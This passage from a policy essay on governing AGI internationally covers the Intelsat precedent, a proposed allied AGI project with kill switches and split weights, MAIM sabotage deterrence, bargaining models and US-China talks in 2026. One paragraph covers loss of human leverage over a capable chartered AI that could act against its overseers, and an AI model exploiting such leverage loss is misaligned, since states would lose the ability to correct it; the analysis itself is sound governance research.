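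In return for control at the start, the United States promised to renegotiate later. Its negotiators expected their lead to shrink, and they thought the early decisions mattered most, especially the choice of satellite. The second treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), took effect in 1973 and capped each governor at 40% of the board's votes. A substantive decision needed the support of either four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, whatever their share of the votes. The United States could therefore block a decision only if at least three other governors also withheld their support. By 1996 its investment share had fallen to 19%, still the largest of any member, according to *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996), a report by GAO,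 Congress's audit agency. The United States also needed Intelsat less by then, because it had allowed private companies to compete with it since 1984. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

Intelsat supports only part of Ikenberry's argument. The United States used its early strength to make technical choices that lasted, but it gave up its voting privileges. It could accept this loss because its armed forces had their own satellites and a communications network cannot overpower the states that own it. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to make such a trade for AGI if it expects its dominance to grow.

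### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes that a coalition modelled on Intelsat build AGI and eventually superintelligence. MacAskill offers the proposal as a tentative best guess and expects many details to be wrong. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the supply of chips. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. The project would hire one or more companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen.

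The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, those that had neither trained frontier models without permission nor attacked members. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Countries would vote in proportion to their equity, and companies would have no vote. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States would run the project from day to day. Major decisions, including the values the AI is trained to follow, the deployment of a model and the release of its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

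The United States might be able to reach the two-thirds majority needed for major decisions alone. If all the equity carried votes, it would need nearly 15 percentage points from other members. But if companies bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, it would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%. The only remaining check would then be the requirement that the founders agree, which the draft treaty attached to the proposal omits.

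MacAskill also wants physical safeguards in case the United States tries to take over the project once AGI is built. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all founding members would have access to kill switches. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to decrypt them. The draft treaty includes the division of the data centres but not the kill switches or the split weights.

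These safeguards would take more control from the United States than the voting rules do. The United States can block any vote, but six of the other eight founders could decrypt the weights without its agreement. If each leader could use the switches alone, New Zealand could halt a project that the United States had mostly paid for. MacAskill suspects that the United States would not accept this, and mentions a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. Even with the weights split, a government that controlled a data centre might be able to copy them unless the hardware prevented it, because the chips must decrypt the weights to run the model.

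### Why Washington might join and Beijing is not a founder

MacAskill lists several incentives for the United States. Other members would share the cost of training, which on current trends would reach $1 trillion for the largest run by the end of the decade. The project could attract foreign researchers who would not want to help one country dominate the world, and Americans reluctant to work for a purely national project. It could also get first claim on advanced chips and add checks against concentration of power.

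Sharing the cost would appeal to the United States only if it could not raise the money itself or wanted to spread the risk, because the other investors would also take a share of the profits. A secure supply of chips is more valuable, but the founders could not guarantee it because TSMC is based in Taiwan, which is not one of them.

The proposal also relies on threats from allies, who could withhold chipmaking equipment, sell it to China, close their markets or build a rival system, which MacAskill calls an "Airbus for AGI". He argues these threats might not need to be very credible, because the United States would still control most decisions. He also thinks the project is more likely if American leaders expect AI to improve explosively, since they would accept larger sacrifices and other countries would take more extreme steps. However, such leaders would also value sole control more,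 so it is unclear whether they would be more willing to share it.

China is not a founder because MacAskill presumes that the United States would refuse. He hopes China will join later, and leaves Taiwan off the list of founders to make that more likely. China has about 17% of the world's population, so its share of the equity reserved for countries in good standing would be about 0.9%. Even if it also bought the entire 23% on sale, it would have about 24% of the votes, too few to block a major decision. It would not hold a kill switch or any part of the weights.

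A 24% share of the gains might be enough for China. In the earlier example of a race with a 20% risk of catastrophe, a laggard with a 20% chance of winning would accept a guaranteed 16%. But China would have to pay for most of its 24%, give up its frontier training and trust the board to keep its promises without being able to block its decisions. If China refused, the project would unite one side of the race, but the race would continue.

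### How much control a leader can keep

Letting a leading state keep more control makes its consent easier to win, but it also means the state cedes less. The table compares a leading state's formal powers under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Can it decide alone? | Can it block a decision alone? | What can others do against its will? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council, permanent member | No | Yes, on matters of substance | Settle matters of procedure |
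| Intelsat from 1964, United States | Yes, on most matters | Yes | Nothing by vote |
| Intelsat from 1973, United States | No | No | Pass anything that all but three governors support |
| Intelsat for AGI, United States | Yes, on ordinary matters | Yes | Use the kill switches, or decrypt the weights if six founders agree |

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) openly accepts this trade-off. Its core idea is to give other countries influence over relatively few decisions, which makes the project more feasible and less bureaucratic. That influence could be a worthwhile check on an American monopoly, but an AI that cannot act without American consent is not equally answerable to all member countries.

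A veto can make the leader easier to win over, because it reduces the leader's fear that the system will fall into the wrong hands. In the earlier chartered-AI inequality, lowering this risk also lowers the terms the leader demands. The same veto would increase the laggard's fear of American capture, but a laggard with poor prospects might sign anyway. With the original values, it expects only 0.30 from a race, so it would accept an equal place even if it saw almost a 70% chance of losing everything under the charter. If it expected to live tolerably well after an American victory, with losing worth 0.5 instead of 0.1, the highest risk it would accept would fall to 44%. Lopsided voting rules are therefore most likely to succeed if China is pessimistic about both the race and its aftermath.

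### Whether control of a superintelligence can be divided

States can divide the income from a superintelligence, or each run their own copies. Final authority over a single system is much harder to divide, because the states need a rule for what it does when they disagree.

A country's share of the votes can hide how much control it has. Suppose the United States has 52% of the votes and the other members vote together with 48%. Under a simple majority rule, the United States has all the control. Under a two-thirds rule, neither side can act without the other. Raising the American share to 60% changes neither result, and no voting rule between the two blocs gives the United States 52% of the control. Intelsat allowed finer gradations of control because Washington could seek the extra votes it needed from several allies, but a dispute between two great powers leaves much less room for such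 gradations.

Rivals could instead take turns or draw lots, as Fearon suggests for prizes that cannot be split. But whoever held a superintelligence first might refuse to hand it over, and a state that lost the draw would have to accept permanent weakness. Dividing authority by subject is more promising for narrow systems. One body could direct an AI that checks training runs while another directs an AI that manages satellite traffic. If a superintelligence had power over both, somebody would have to decide where one subject ended and the other began.

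Joint consent is probably the best way to share control of such a system, though it lets each state block actions but not direct the system alone. States can therefore share some control, most reliably the power to veto.

Even an agreed division of votes might not last. Forethought argues for fixed voting weights because a country could otherwise gain votes by rapidly expanding its population after AGI, through digital citizens or children gestated in artificial wombs and raised by robots. Votes based on use of the system, as in Intelsat, could be manipulated in a similar way. But the distribution of people or power could shift far from the fixed weights, and a state that had become much stronger would have more reason to break the charter.

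### Votes over an AI that acts on its own

Members' votes mattered in Intelsat partly because the network needed their ground stations. The UN similarly depends on its members for troops, because it never got the military force its founders expected. Forethought describes a superintelligence that might automate more than 99% of the economy and rapidly build its own army. Such a system would not need member states' cooperation, so their votes would matter only if it reliably obeyed those votes.

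Even an obedient AI would leave its governors with less to decide. Intelsat's board had to meet at least four times a year, but a superintelligence could make millions of decisions between meetings. The governors would mostly vote on standing instructions and would probably depend on the AI to explain what it had done and what each option would do.

A veto in the Security Council protects the state that casts it because the Council takes no action when it cannot agree. But if a board cannot agree on new instructions for an AI that is already running, the AI continues under the old ones, so a state that could block every new instruction might still be unable to stop an existing policy that harmed it.

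A charter could make the AI's authority lapse unless both Washington and Beijing renewed it. Either government could then end the arrangement by withholding its vote, so neither would have ceded control permanently. Without such a rule, votes would matter most while the members were writing the AI's mandate and much less once the AI was enforcing it. A government that consented in exchange for votes would still want protection in case the AI, or the states directing it, ignored them.

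## Security guarantees, and threats against going it alone

States usually protect one another through security guarantees. A positive guarantee is a promise to defend another state from attack, and a negative guarantee is a promise not to attack it. Only a strong state can usefully promise to defend others, but any potential attacker can promise not to attack, and may lose little by breaking that promise.

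### The American nuclear umbrella

The United States gave its Cold War allies security guarantees. Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, an armed attack on one member counts as an attack on all, although each member decides how to respond. It also signed separate defence treaties with Japan, South Korea and Australia, and signalled to adversaries that it might use nuclear weapons to defend an ally, a commitment known as the nuclear umbrella.

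The United States' promise to defend its allies was hard to believe because keeping it might lead to the destruction of American cities. In 1961 President de Gaulle asked President Kennedy whether America would really trade New York for Paris, and France, which had tested a nuclear bomb the year before, went on to build its own arsenal. The United States made the promise more believable to other allies by stationing troops and nuclear weapons on their soil, so that an invader would have to kill Americans from the start.

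After President Nixon withdrew one of the two American divisions in South Korea in 1971, President Park Chung-hee began a secret nuclear weapons programme. Washington signalled that it might withdraw its protection and its help with civilian reactors. South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and soon dropped its plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. The guarantee worked partly because the United States could withdraw it. The United States kept providing protection and South Korea kept holding back from nuclear weapons, and either could stop. This fits a rule of thumb from Karl Mueller's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, that rewards work best when they are continuous and depend on good behaviour.

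### The Budapest Memorandum

Ukraine got a weaker promise. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were on Ukrainian soil, the third-largest arsenal in the world, though Moscow kept the launch codes. Ukraine wanted a binding guarantee in return for giving them up. American negotiators would offer only "assurances", because they thought "guarantee" implied a duty to fight. On 5 December 1994, the United States, Russia and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum with Ukraine and promised to:

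1. respect its independence, sovereignty and existing borders;
2. refrain from threatening or using force against it, except in self-defence or as the UN Charter otherwise allows;
3. refrain from economic coercion aimed at its sovereign rights;
4. seek immediate Security Council action to help it if it faced aggression, or a threat of aggression, involving nuclear weapons;
5. never use nuclear weapons against it, unless it attacked them or their allies alongside a nuclear-armed state;
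6. consult one another if a question arose about these commitments.

Nothing on the list obliges anyone to defend Ukraine. The fourth promise comes closest, but it covers only nuclear aggression and only commits the signatories to seek action from the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

Ukraine also received payment. In January 1994, the American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents signed a statement under which Russia would supply fuel for Ukrainian power stations in return for the uranium in the warheads, starting with 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. The United States would advance Russia $60 million to start the exchange and give Ukraine at least $175 million to help dismantle the weapons. The last warheads left Ukraine in June 1996.

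In early 2014 Russia annexed Crimea, then armed and backed separatists in eastern Ukraine. Ukraine asked for the consultations the memorandum provided for, but Russia's foreign minister would not meet his Ukrainian counterpart. President Putin suggested that a revolution had created a new state in Ukraine, with which Russia had signed nothing. Britain and the United States responded with sanctions and aid. In February 2022 Russia invaded the whole country, and the next day it vetoed a Security Council resolution against the invasion. Britain, the United States and others then sent weapons worth tens of billions of dollars, far more than the memorandum required, but no troops.

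Keeping the warheads might not have saved Ukraine. Ukraine would have needed time and money to gain control of them, and both Moscow and Washington would have tried to stop it. But the case is discouraging for a state considering a similar exchange. Ukraine had delivered everything it owed by 1996, but it needed the promises it received in return to hold forever. A leading AI power that shipped its chips abroad in return for a pledge would be in the same position, with no foreign troops on its soil to make the pledge believable.

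### What anyone could guarantee to a superpower

The United States and China could not copy South Korea's arrangement either, because the only state strong enough to protect either of them is the other, which it fears. Europe and Japan might promise to defend China against an American attack, but China would hardly believe them, since they rely on the United States for their own defence. This leaves negative guarantees, and Aarne and Petrie describe two that their security processors might help to verify.

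The first, a balance-of-power guarantee, would stop any major state from getting far ahead of the others in AI. States could cap the computing power used to train a model, but the state with more chips could still run more AI researchers to find better algorithms. Capping a model's measured abilities would be more direct but would need tests that nobody could cheat. States could also give one another vetoes over new training runs, or share their best models. They could make the sharing irrevocable by letting a laggard run the leader's model privately on its own chips. The chips would prevent the laggard from copying the weights, and the leader could not switch the model off. This would be worth much more to the laggard than access over the internet.

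Under a sovereignty guarantee, the leader would keep its lead but promise not to threaten others with it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted one technology that could undermine a rival's nuclear deterrent, but checking for unknown technologies that could do the same would mean monitoring a country's whole research system. A broader guarantee would ban powerful new offensive weapons, which would also protect states without nuclear weapons. Aarne and Petrie imagine that a state could prove it had trained its drones to refuse offensive missions, and count this among their most speculative ideas.

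The two guarantees conflict because a sovereignty guarantee preserves the leader's advantage and a balance-of-power guarantee removes it. A laggard with only a sovereignty guarantee would become less able to punish a breach each year, and would end up relying on the leader's goodwill, as Ukraine relied on Russia's. A balance-of-power guarantee avoids this by keeping each side strong enough to retaliate, but it requires the leader to give up the advantage that made it reluctant to sign. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons will still deter a state with far better AI, China could accept a sovereignty guarantee and keep its own arsenal as insurance. If he is wrong, only a balance of power would protect it.

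In theory, a chartered AI could offer both superpowers a positive security guarantee that no state can, because it would be stronger than either of them. Even if both governments trusted its design, though, they might have little leverage over it. South Korea, by contrast, could threaten to build a bomb if American protection failed. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) traces human leverage over an AI to two sources: the AI's dependence on what people supply, and the harm they can do to it if bargaining fails. Both shrink as the AI becomes more capable. The arrangement then lasts only while the AI stays aligned with human interests, which the paper argues requires someone to keep penalizing misaligned versions. States that had given up the means to do so could not enforce the AI's guarantee.

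The superpowers would keep more leverage if a chartered AI had a smaller job. Aarne and Petrie note that enforced sharing is hard to arrange without a trusted third party, similar to an escrow agent. A chartered AI might hold a copy of each superpower's newest model and release it to the other if the model's owner broke the agreement. This would protect the balance of power without giving the AI command of any weapons, and each superpower would still defend itself.

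### Acquiescence, agreement or coercion

Other states can offer a leading AI power guarantees that make consent safer, or they can make refusal more dangerous. The rival AI deployment problem describes the position of a state that has convincing evidence that a rival will probably be able to deploy advanced AI within two years, and that fears what the rival will do with it. The state can acquiesce, seek an agreement before deployment, or threaten coercion.

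States sometimes let a rival gain power without going to war. Britain did when the United States replaced it as the leading power, and so did the United States when it lost its nuclear monopoly. But the political scientist Graham Allison counted 16 cases since about 1500 in which a rising power challenged a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. An agreement on AI would face the commitment problem, and it would also have to settle when the AI was safe enough to deploy and what its owner could use it for. Other states could easily accept medical research, but they would find it harder to accept physics research that might lead to new weapons.

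Coercion can progress from sanctions to covert sabotage and then military strikes. Iran's nuclear programme has faced all three, including sabotage by Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked uranium centrifuges. States can use these measures without a rival's consent, though each risks escalation. The threat of attack also gives a state about to deploy advanced AI more reason to negotiate.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

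*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) builds a theory of deterrence on such threats. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads Meta's AI work. They argue that a state racing for dominance endangers its rivals whether it controls a superintelligence or loses control of one. Its rivals will therefore sabotage the project before it is finished, and because states know this, none will try. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists.

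The sabotage could escalate in steps. A state would begin by spying on the rival's developers, then secretly corrupt training runs or make chips fail more often. If that did not work, it could attack cooling systems and power plants with obvious cyberattacks, then bomb data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state could protect itself by building underground, because that would take three to five times as long as building a normal data centre and give rivals years to interfere.

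They want states to make this standoff safer by explaining beforehand what would provoke each step, building data centres far from cities and agreeing not to fortify them. The threat of sabotage would also give states leverage to demand inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is breaking the rules. Eventually the rivals could share off-switches. This arrangement is close to a chartered AI that monitors and enforces, and states would consent to it because they fear sabotage, even if payments and votes could not persuade them.

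But MAIM could also block a charter. If the United States and its allies began to build a chartered superintelligence without China, Beijing would probably see the project as a bid for dominance under another name and would have the same reason to sabotage it.

### What rivals can observe

The threat works only if states know when to carry it out. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that they often won't. Spies can count chips and data centres, but the decisive advance might be a better algorithm, which is harder to detect. DeepSeek-R1 surprised American officials in January 2025 for much the same reason. Progress could also come too fast, or in too many laboratories, for intelligence services to follow. Spying adds to the tension because an agent who can monitor a project can also steal from it.

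A government that misses a rival's AI breakthrough may find that the rival has become dominant, while one that mistakes a new cloud service for a superintelligence project may start a war. False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose, for illustration, that in any year there is a 2% chance that a rival is about to gain a decisive lead, that analysts would detect this 90% of the time, and that they raise a false alarm in 10% of other years. Fewer than one in six alarms would then be real.

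Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, and that their inspection proposals would reduce it. This is fair, but a standing policy of sabotage also makes governments more likely to act on a mistake.

The one activity they name that should provoke sabotage is fully autonomous AI research, in which a large population of AIs designs its successors. This may be hard to recognise from outside. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, already see early stages of it in the work that AI coding agents do for AI developers, so a spy would have to notice when people stopped directing that work. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that rivals must detect the dangerous level of progress while they still have time to interrupt it. David Abecassis of MIRI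 has suggested that the final stage might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months or years, and that states could choose an earlier trigger if necessary. They also defend some vagueness, noting that American generals have never said exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid.

### Escalation and preventive war

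Even a state that knew when to attack a rival's AI project might be unable to. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither superpower could hit the hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He also expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, which leaves no obvious moment to attack. An earlier critique, which he wrote with his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, argues that a threatened state may as well continue its project, since it would lose the project whether it complied or was sabotaged.

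Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend money on defences, and might choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it ignored repeated warnings, its rivals would at least know its intentions. They add that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation or on anyone knowing who carried out the sabotage. They expect it to give states some years to build something more stable.

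That argument is strongest for covert sabotage, which may also be the first method to fail. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who prefer deterrence to racing, warn that better surveillance and cybersecurity could leave missile strikes as the only remaining threat, which they consider dangerously unstable. Retaliation in kind may not deter the attacker either. Mueller points out that a state losing the race might gladly accept the loss of its own AI industry in exchange for destroying the leader's.

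Nuclear deterrence is sturdier because the victim of an attack can strike back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how much a nuclear first strike must be worth before a state will attempt it:

*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

Here *π* is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, *D* is the damage from retaliation and *I* is the cost of the strike. If *D* is 100 and *I* is 1, a successful strike must be worth about 12 to justify the attempt when the chance of success is 90%, and 910 when it is 10%. The paper argues that the risk of retaliation would not restrain states in a race to AGI, because the winner would dominate the loser so completely that the loser could not strike back. This assumes that AGI would neutralise nuclear weapons, which Fearon disputes.

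Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that fear of falling behind would lead to war between the superpowers. Officials may regard superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the programme, and it is hard to imagine either country risking nuclear war over seemingly harmless research. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and clear signs that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself might seem just as alarming. Taiwan is already a possible cause of war, and an AI race would add to the tension. Hendrycks and Khoja think that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might turn to preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leading countries' models.

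Mazarr would replace the threats with a negative guarantee, in which the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work, so he would also disperse and harden AI facilities. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want to deter conflict by making the AI industry resilient. A promise not to attack is more believable when an attack would fail, which gives this approach an advantage over the Budapest Memorandum. But a state that meant to break away from an agreement would also harden its data centres, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep them vulnerable.

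### How threats change the bargaining range

In Fearon's bargaining model, a threat of sabotage lowers the value of refusing a deal. Suppose the United States and China are competing for 100 units. In a race, the United States has an 80% chance of taking everything, and each side loses 5 units by racing. Suppose also that Chinese sabotage would cut the American chance to 60%, and that each side would lose another 10 units from the sabotage and the American response.

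| If there is no deal | US minimum | Chinese minimum | US share in a possible deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race without sabotage | 75 | 15 | 75 to 85 |
| Race with sabotage | 45 | 25 | 45 to 75 |

The threat widens the bargaining range from 10 units to 30 and moves it in China's favour. An equal split, which the United States would have refused, becomes acceptable to both. The threat is credible because, if the United States refused to deal, China would expect 25 units with sabotage and only 15 without. If American retaliation raised China's extra loss from 10 units to 25, sabotage would leave China with only 10. The threat would then be a bluff, and the range would return to its original width.

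With the same numbers, China may have reason to attack. Suppose new American defences will make sabotage impossible next year. The United States will then be able to insist on 85 units and leave China 15. China can get 25 by attacking now, so it attacks, and the two countries together lose 30 units to the race and the sabotage. Both would have preferred a lasting split of, say, 65 to 35, but the United States had no way to commit itself to keeping that split after the threat was gone. China would also attack if it wrongly believed the defences would work.

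More generous American terms today would not solve this unless the United States still honoured them next year. It could ensure that by leaving its data centres exposed to sabotage, so that China could still punish a breach. But it would then have to accept the risk of sabotage for as long as it wanted the agreement to last.

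## Who decides in Washington and Beijing, and what they have said

The bargaining examples so far leave out domestic politics and treat the United States and China as two people dividing a prize. The political scientist Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) gives the standard account of how domestic politics affects negotiations, describing diplomacy as a two-level game. Negotiators look for terms that both governments can accept, but each also needs the consent of people at home who could block the agreement or fail to carry it out, such as legislators, generals, company owners or party colleagues. Putnam called the agreements that would win this consent a country's win-set. Two countries can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

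### How approval at home changes the bargain

In the earlier example of a race without sabotage, the United States would accept no less than 75 of 100 units and China no less than 15, so any American share from 75 to 85 was possible. Suppose the deal also needs the Senate's approval, and the 100 senators' minimum demands are spread evenly from 60 to 90 units. A simple majority would approve an American share of about 75, but a two-thirds majority would insist on about 80, which halves the range of possible deals to about 80 to 85.

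A small win-set, meaning a narrow range of deals that could be ratified at home, can help a negotiator. If the two presidents split the surplus evenly, the United States would get 80 of the 100 units without the two-thirds rule and 82.5 with it, because the American president could truthfully say that the Senate would reject anything below 80. But the rule can also prevent a deal. If China's leaders held out for 22 units, the United States could get at most 78. Both presidents and a simple majority of senators would accept that, but the remaining senators would block it.

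Putnam distinguished two ways a deal can fail. In voluntary defection, a government breaks its word because it gains by doing so, which is the commitment problem. In involuntary defection, a government wants to keep its word but cannot get the approval it needs. The other side may not be able to tell which has happened, since a government that has changed its mind can blame its legislature.

Foreign pressure can also enlarge a win-set. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, Putnam's main case, the United States promised to let domestic oil prices rise to world levels, and West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies. In each government, some officials already wanted the policy but had been losing the argument, and the foreign demand helped them win it.

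### When leaders and their countries want different things

A leader may also value a deal differently than the country does. Suppose again that racing is worth 75 units to the United States. A president who valued a place in history at 8 units would want to sign a deal worth 70, even though it would leave the country worse off. If a deal were worth 80, the country would gain from it, but a president might still refuse because signing would lose them campaign donors and the next election, which they counted as a loss of 10.

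If racing were worth 15 units to China and a charter were worth 25, the leadership might still refuse the charter. The charter might require inspections that weakened the Communist Party's control of information, and if the leadership counted that as a loss of 12, it would value the charter at only 13. The leadership might also accept a charter worth only 12 to the country if foreign governments promised not to undermine the Party's rule and it valued that promise at 5, for a total of 17.

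The U.S. Senate can stop a president from ceding too much control, but it cannot make a reluctant president negotiate. China has no independent body that can stop its leaders from doing so or make them negotiate.

### Who could block a charter in Washington

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty. If all 100 vote, 34 can defeat it. The 17 least populous states, home to about 7% of Americans, elect 34 senators. Neither party has had 67 seats since the 1960s, so a treaty needs support from both. The Senate approved the UN Charter, which gave the United States a veto. But in 1999 it rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, with 48 senators in favour, although the United States had already stopped testing.

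Presidents can avoid the Senate's two-thirds rule for treaties. Richard Nixon submitted the 1972 limits on offensive missiles to both houses of Congress, where they needed only simple majorities. Barack Obama joined the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran without a vote of approval, and Donald Trump left it in 2018. Such agreements are easier to make, but the next president may have little trouble leaving them, so Beijing would trust them less. Senate approval would not remove this risk, since George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the Senate had approved, without seeking its consent.

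AI companies have no vote on a treaty, but they own the chips and models it would cover. They can lobby senators, fund those senators' election opponents and challenge the implementing laws in court. If a company hid a data centre from inspectors, the United States would be in breach of the treaty even if the president wanted to comply.

The armed forces matter because senators ask for their opinion. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the Limited Test Ban Treaty only on conditions that included continued underground testing and well-funded weapons laboratories. President Kennedy accepted these conditions, and the Senate approved the treaty 80 to 19. For AI, the equivalent might be an exemption for military data centres, which would reassure American generals but look like a large loophole to China.

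Officials in the executive branch disagree too. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that, around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the State Department and the Treasury imposed sanctions on Chinese companies, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities in a memo of "industrial-scale" theft of American AI. The Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before Trump and Xi met again in November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, first spoke of differences with the commerce secretary over those restrictions, then played them down.

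### Who could block one in Beijing

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies China's important treaties. In practice the Party leadership decides, and Xi Jinping heads the Party, the state and the commission that commands the armed forces. If he wanted a charter, ratification would probably not stop it. Putnam noted that such a government bargains at a disadvantage, because its negotiators cannot easily claim that domestic opposition rules out a bad deal.

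China's win-set, the range of agreements its leadership would accept, is not necessarily large. It depends on what a few people want, and outsiders know little about that. One clue is that, according to Bessent, Chinese buyers ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips China is allowed to buy, while they tried to build their own. His account is not impartial, but if it is right, China is accepting slower progress now to depend less on the United States. A leadership with that preference would be wary of depending on an AI it only partly controlled.

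Xi also needs others to carry out any agreement he signs. Provincial governments compete to attract AI companies, and the army would have to admit inspectors to its own data centres. Foreign governments would struggle to tell whether a violation was Xi's policy or a subordinate's decision.

### What Washington has said

American officials have repeatedly rejected international control of AI in broad terms. In September 2025 Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) reports that Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that calls for international supervision were a "globalist scheme". He compared warnings about AI to warnings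 about climate change, which he also rejects.

A few days later, after the two governments had agreed to hold talks on AI, Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes this and adds that Washington has asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI.

Reports differ on the wording of Trump's latest statement on AI. On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. According to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), he then said "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The Turkish agency Anadolu, in a report whose title translates as *Trump opposes "globalist regulation" of AI at the APEC summit in China* (2026), has "globalist"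 instead of "robust". Either version rules out a charter, since Trump was at least repeating his objection to international bodies. If IANS is right, he also opposed strict national rules, which are all that most American advocates of regulation are asking for.

Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, traces this position to a belief that AI is a race with an end, which one country can and should win. He thinks China's leaders, like the Biden administration, see a contest for advantage that has no end. A government that believes the race can be won will demand more before giving it up.

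### What Beijing has said

China often says it wants an international AI body. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters, and Xi Jinping promoted the proposal that autumn. China said the organization would share the benefits of AI, particularly with developing countries, and coordinate national rules. It did not propose letting the organization inspect Chinese laboratories or overrule the Chinese government.

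On 28 September 2026 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called talks with Washington an "important pathway" and said that the UN should have a central role in governing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). Beijing gives up little by taking this position, because it has a veto in the Security Council and, as Werbach points out, American hostility to international organisations increases Chinese influence in them. China's support for the UN is therefore weak evidence that it would obey a UN body with power over Chinese AI.

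### The agreements of September and November 2026

At their May 2026 summit in Beijing, Trump and Xi agreed to new talks on AI safety. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts of the summit and finds that they used similar words for different things. Washington presented a set of practical deals, while Beijing presented a doctrine about how the two countries should treat each other.

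Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September produced more definite results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The White House published the same two points but called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". It also said that both sides had agreed to use Trump's new name for the technology, although that name does not appear in China's list.

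Neither account includes limits on what a country may build or do with AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. Bessent has said that future talks could cover protocols for dealing with uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

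Some Americans support the talks more for what they reveal about China than for any restraint they might produce. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in China, who values dialogue because it shows the United States what China is doing and where it is vulnerable. This argument could win over sceptical senators, but it would also give Beijing a reason to say less.

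The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against the risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua attributes this view to Xi without claiming that Trump agreed. China had already taken this position in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which used almost the same words about the duties of AI developers.

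The next day, Bessent announced on television that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the order to start a campaign. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how it would work.

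| | In both governments' published accounts | In one government's account or an official's remarks |
|---|---|---|
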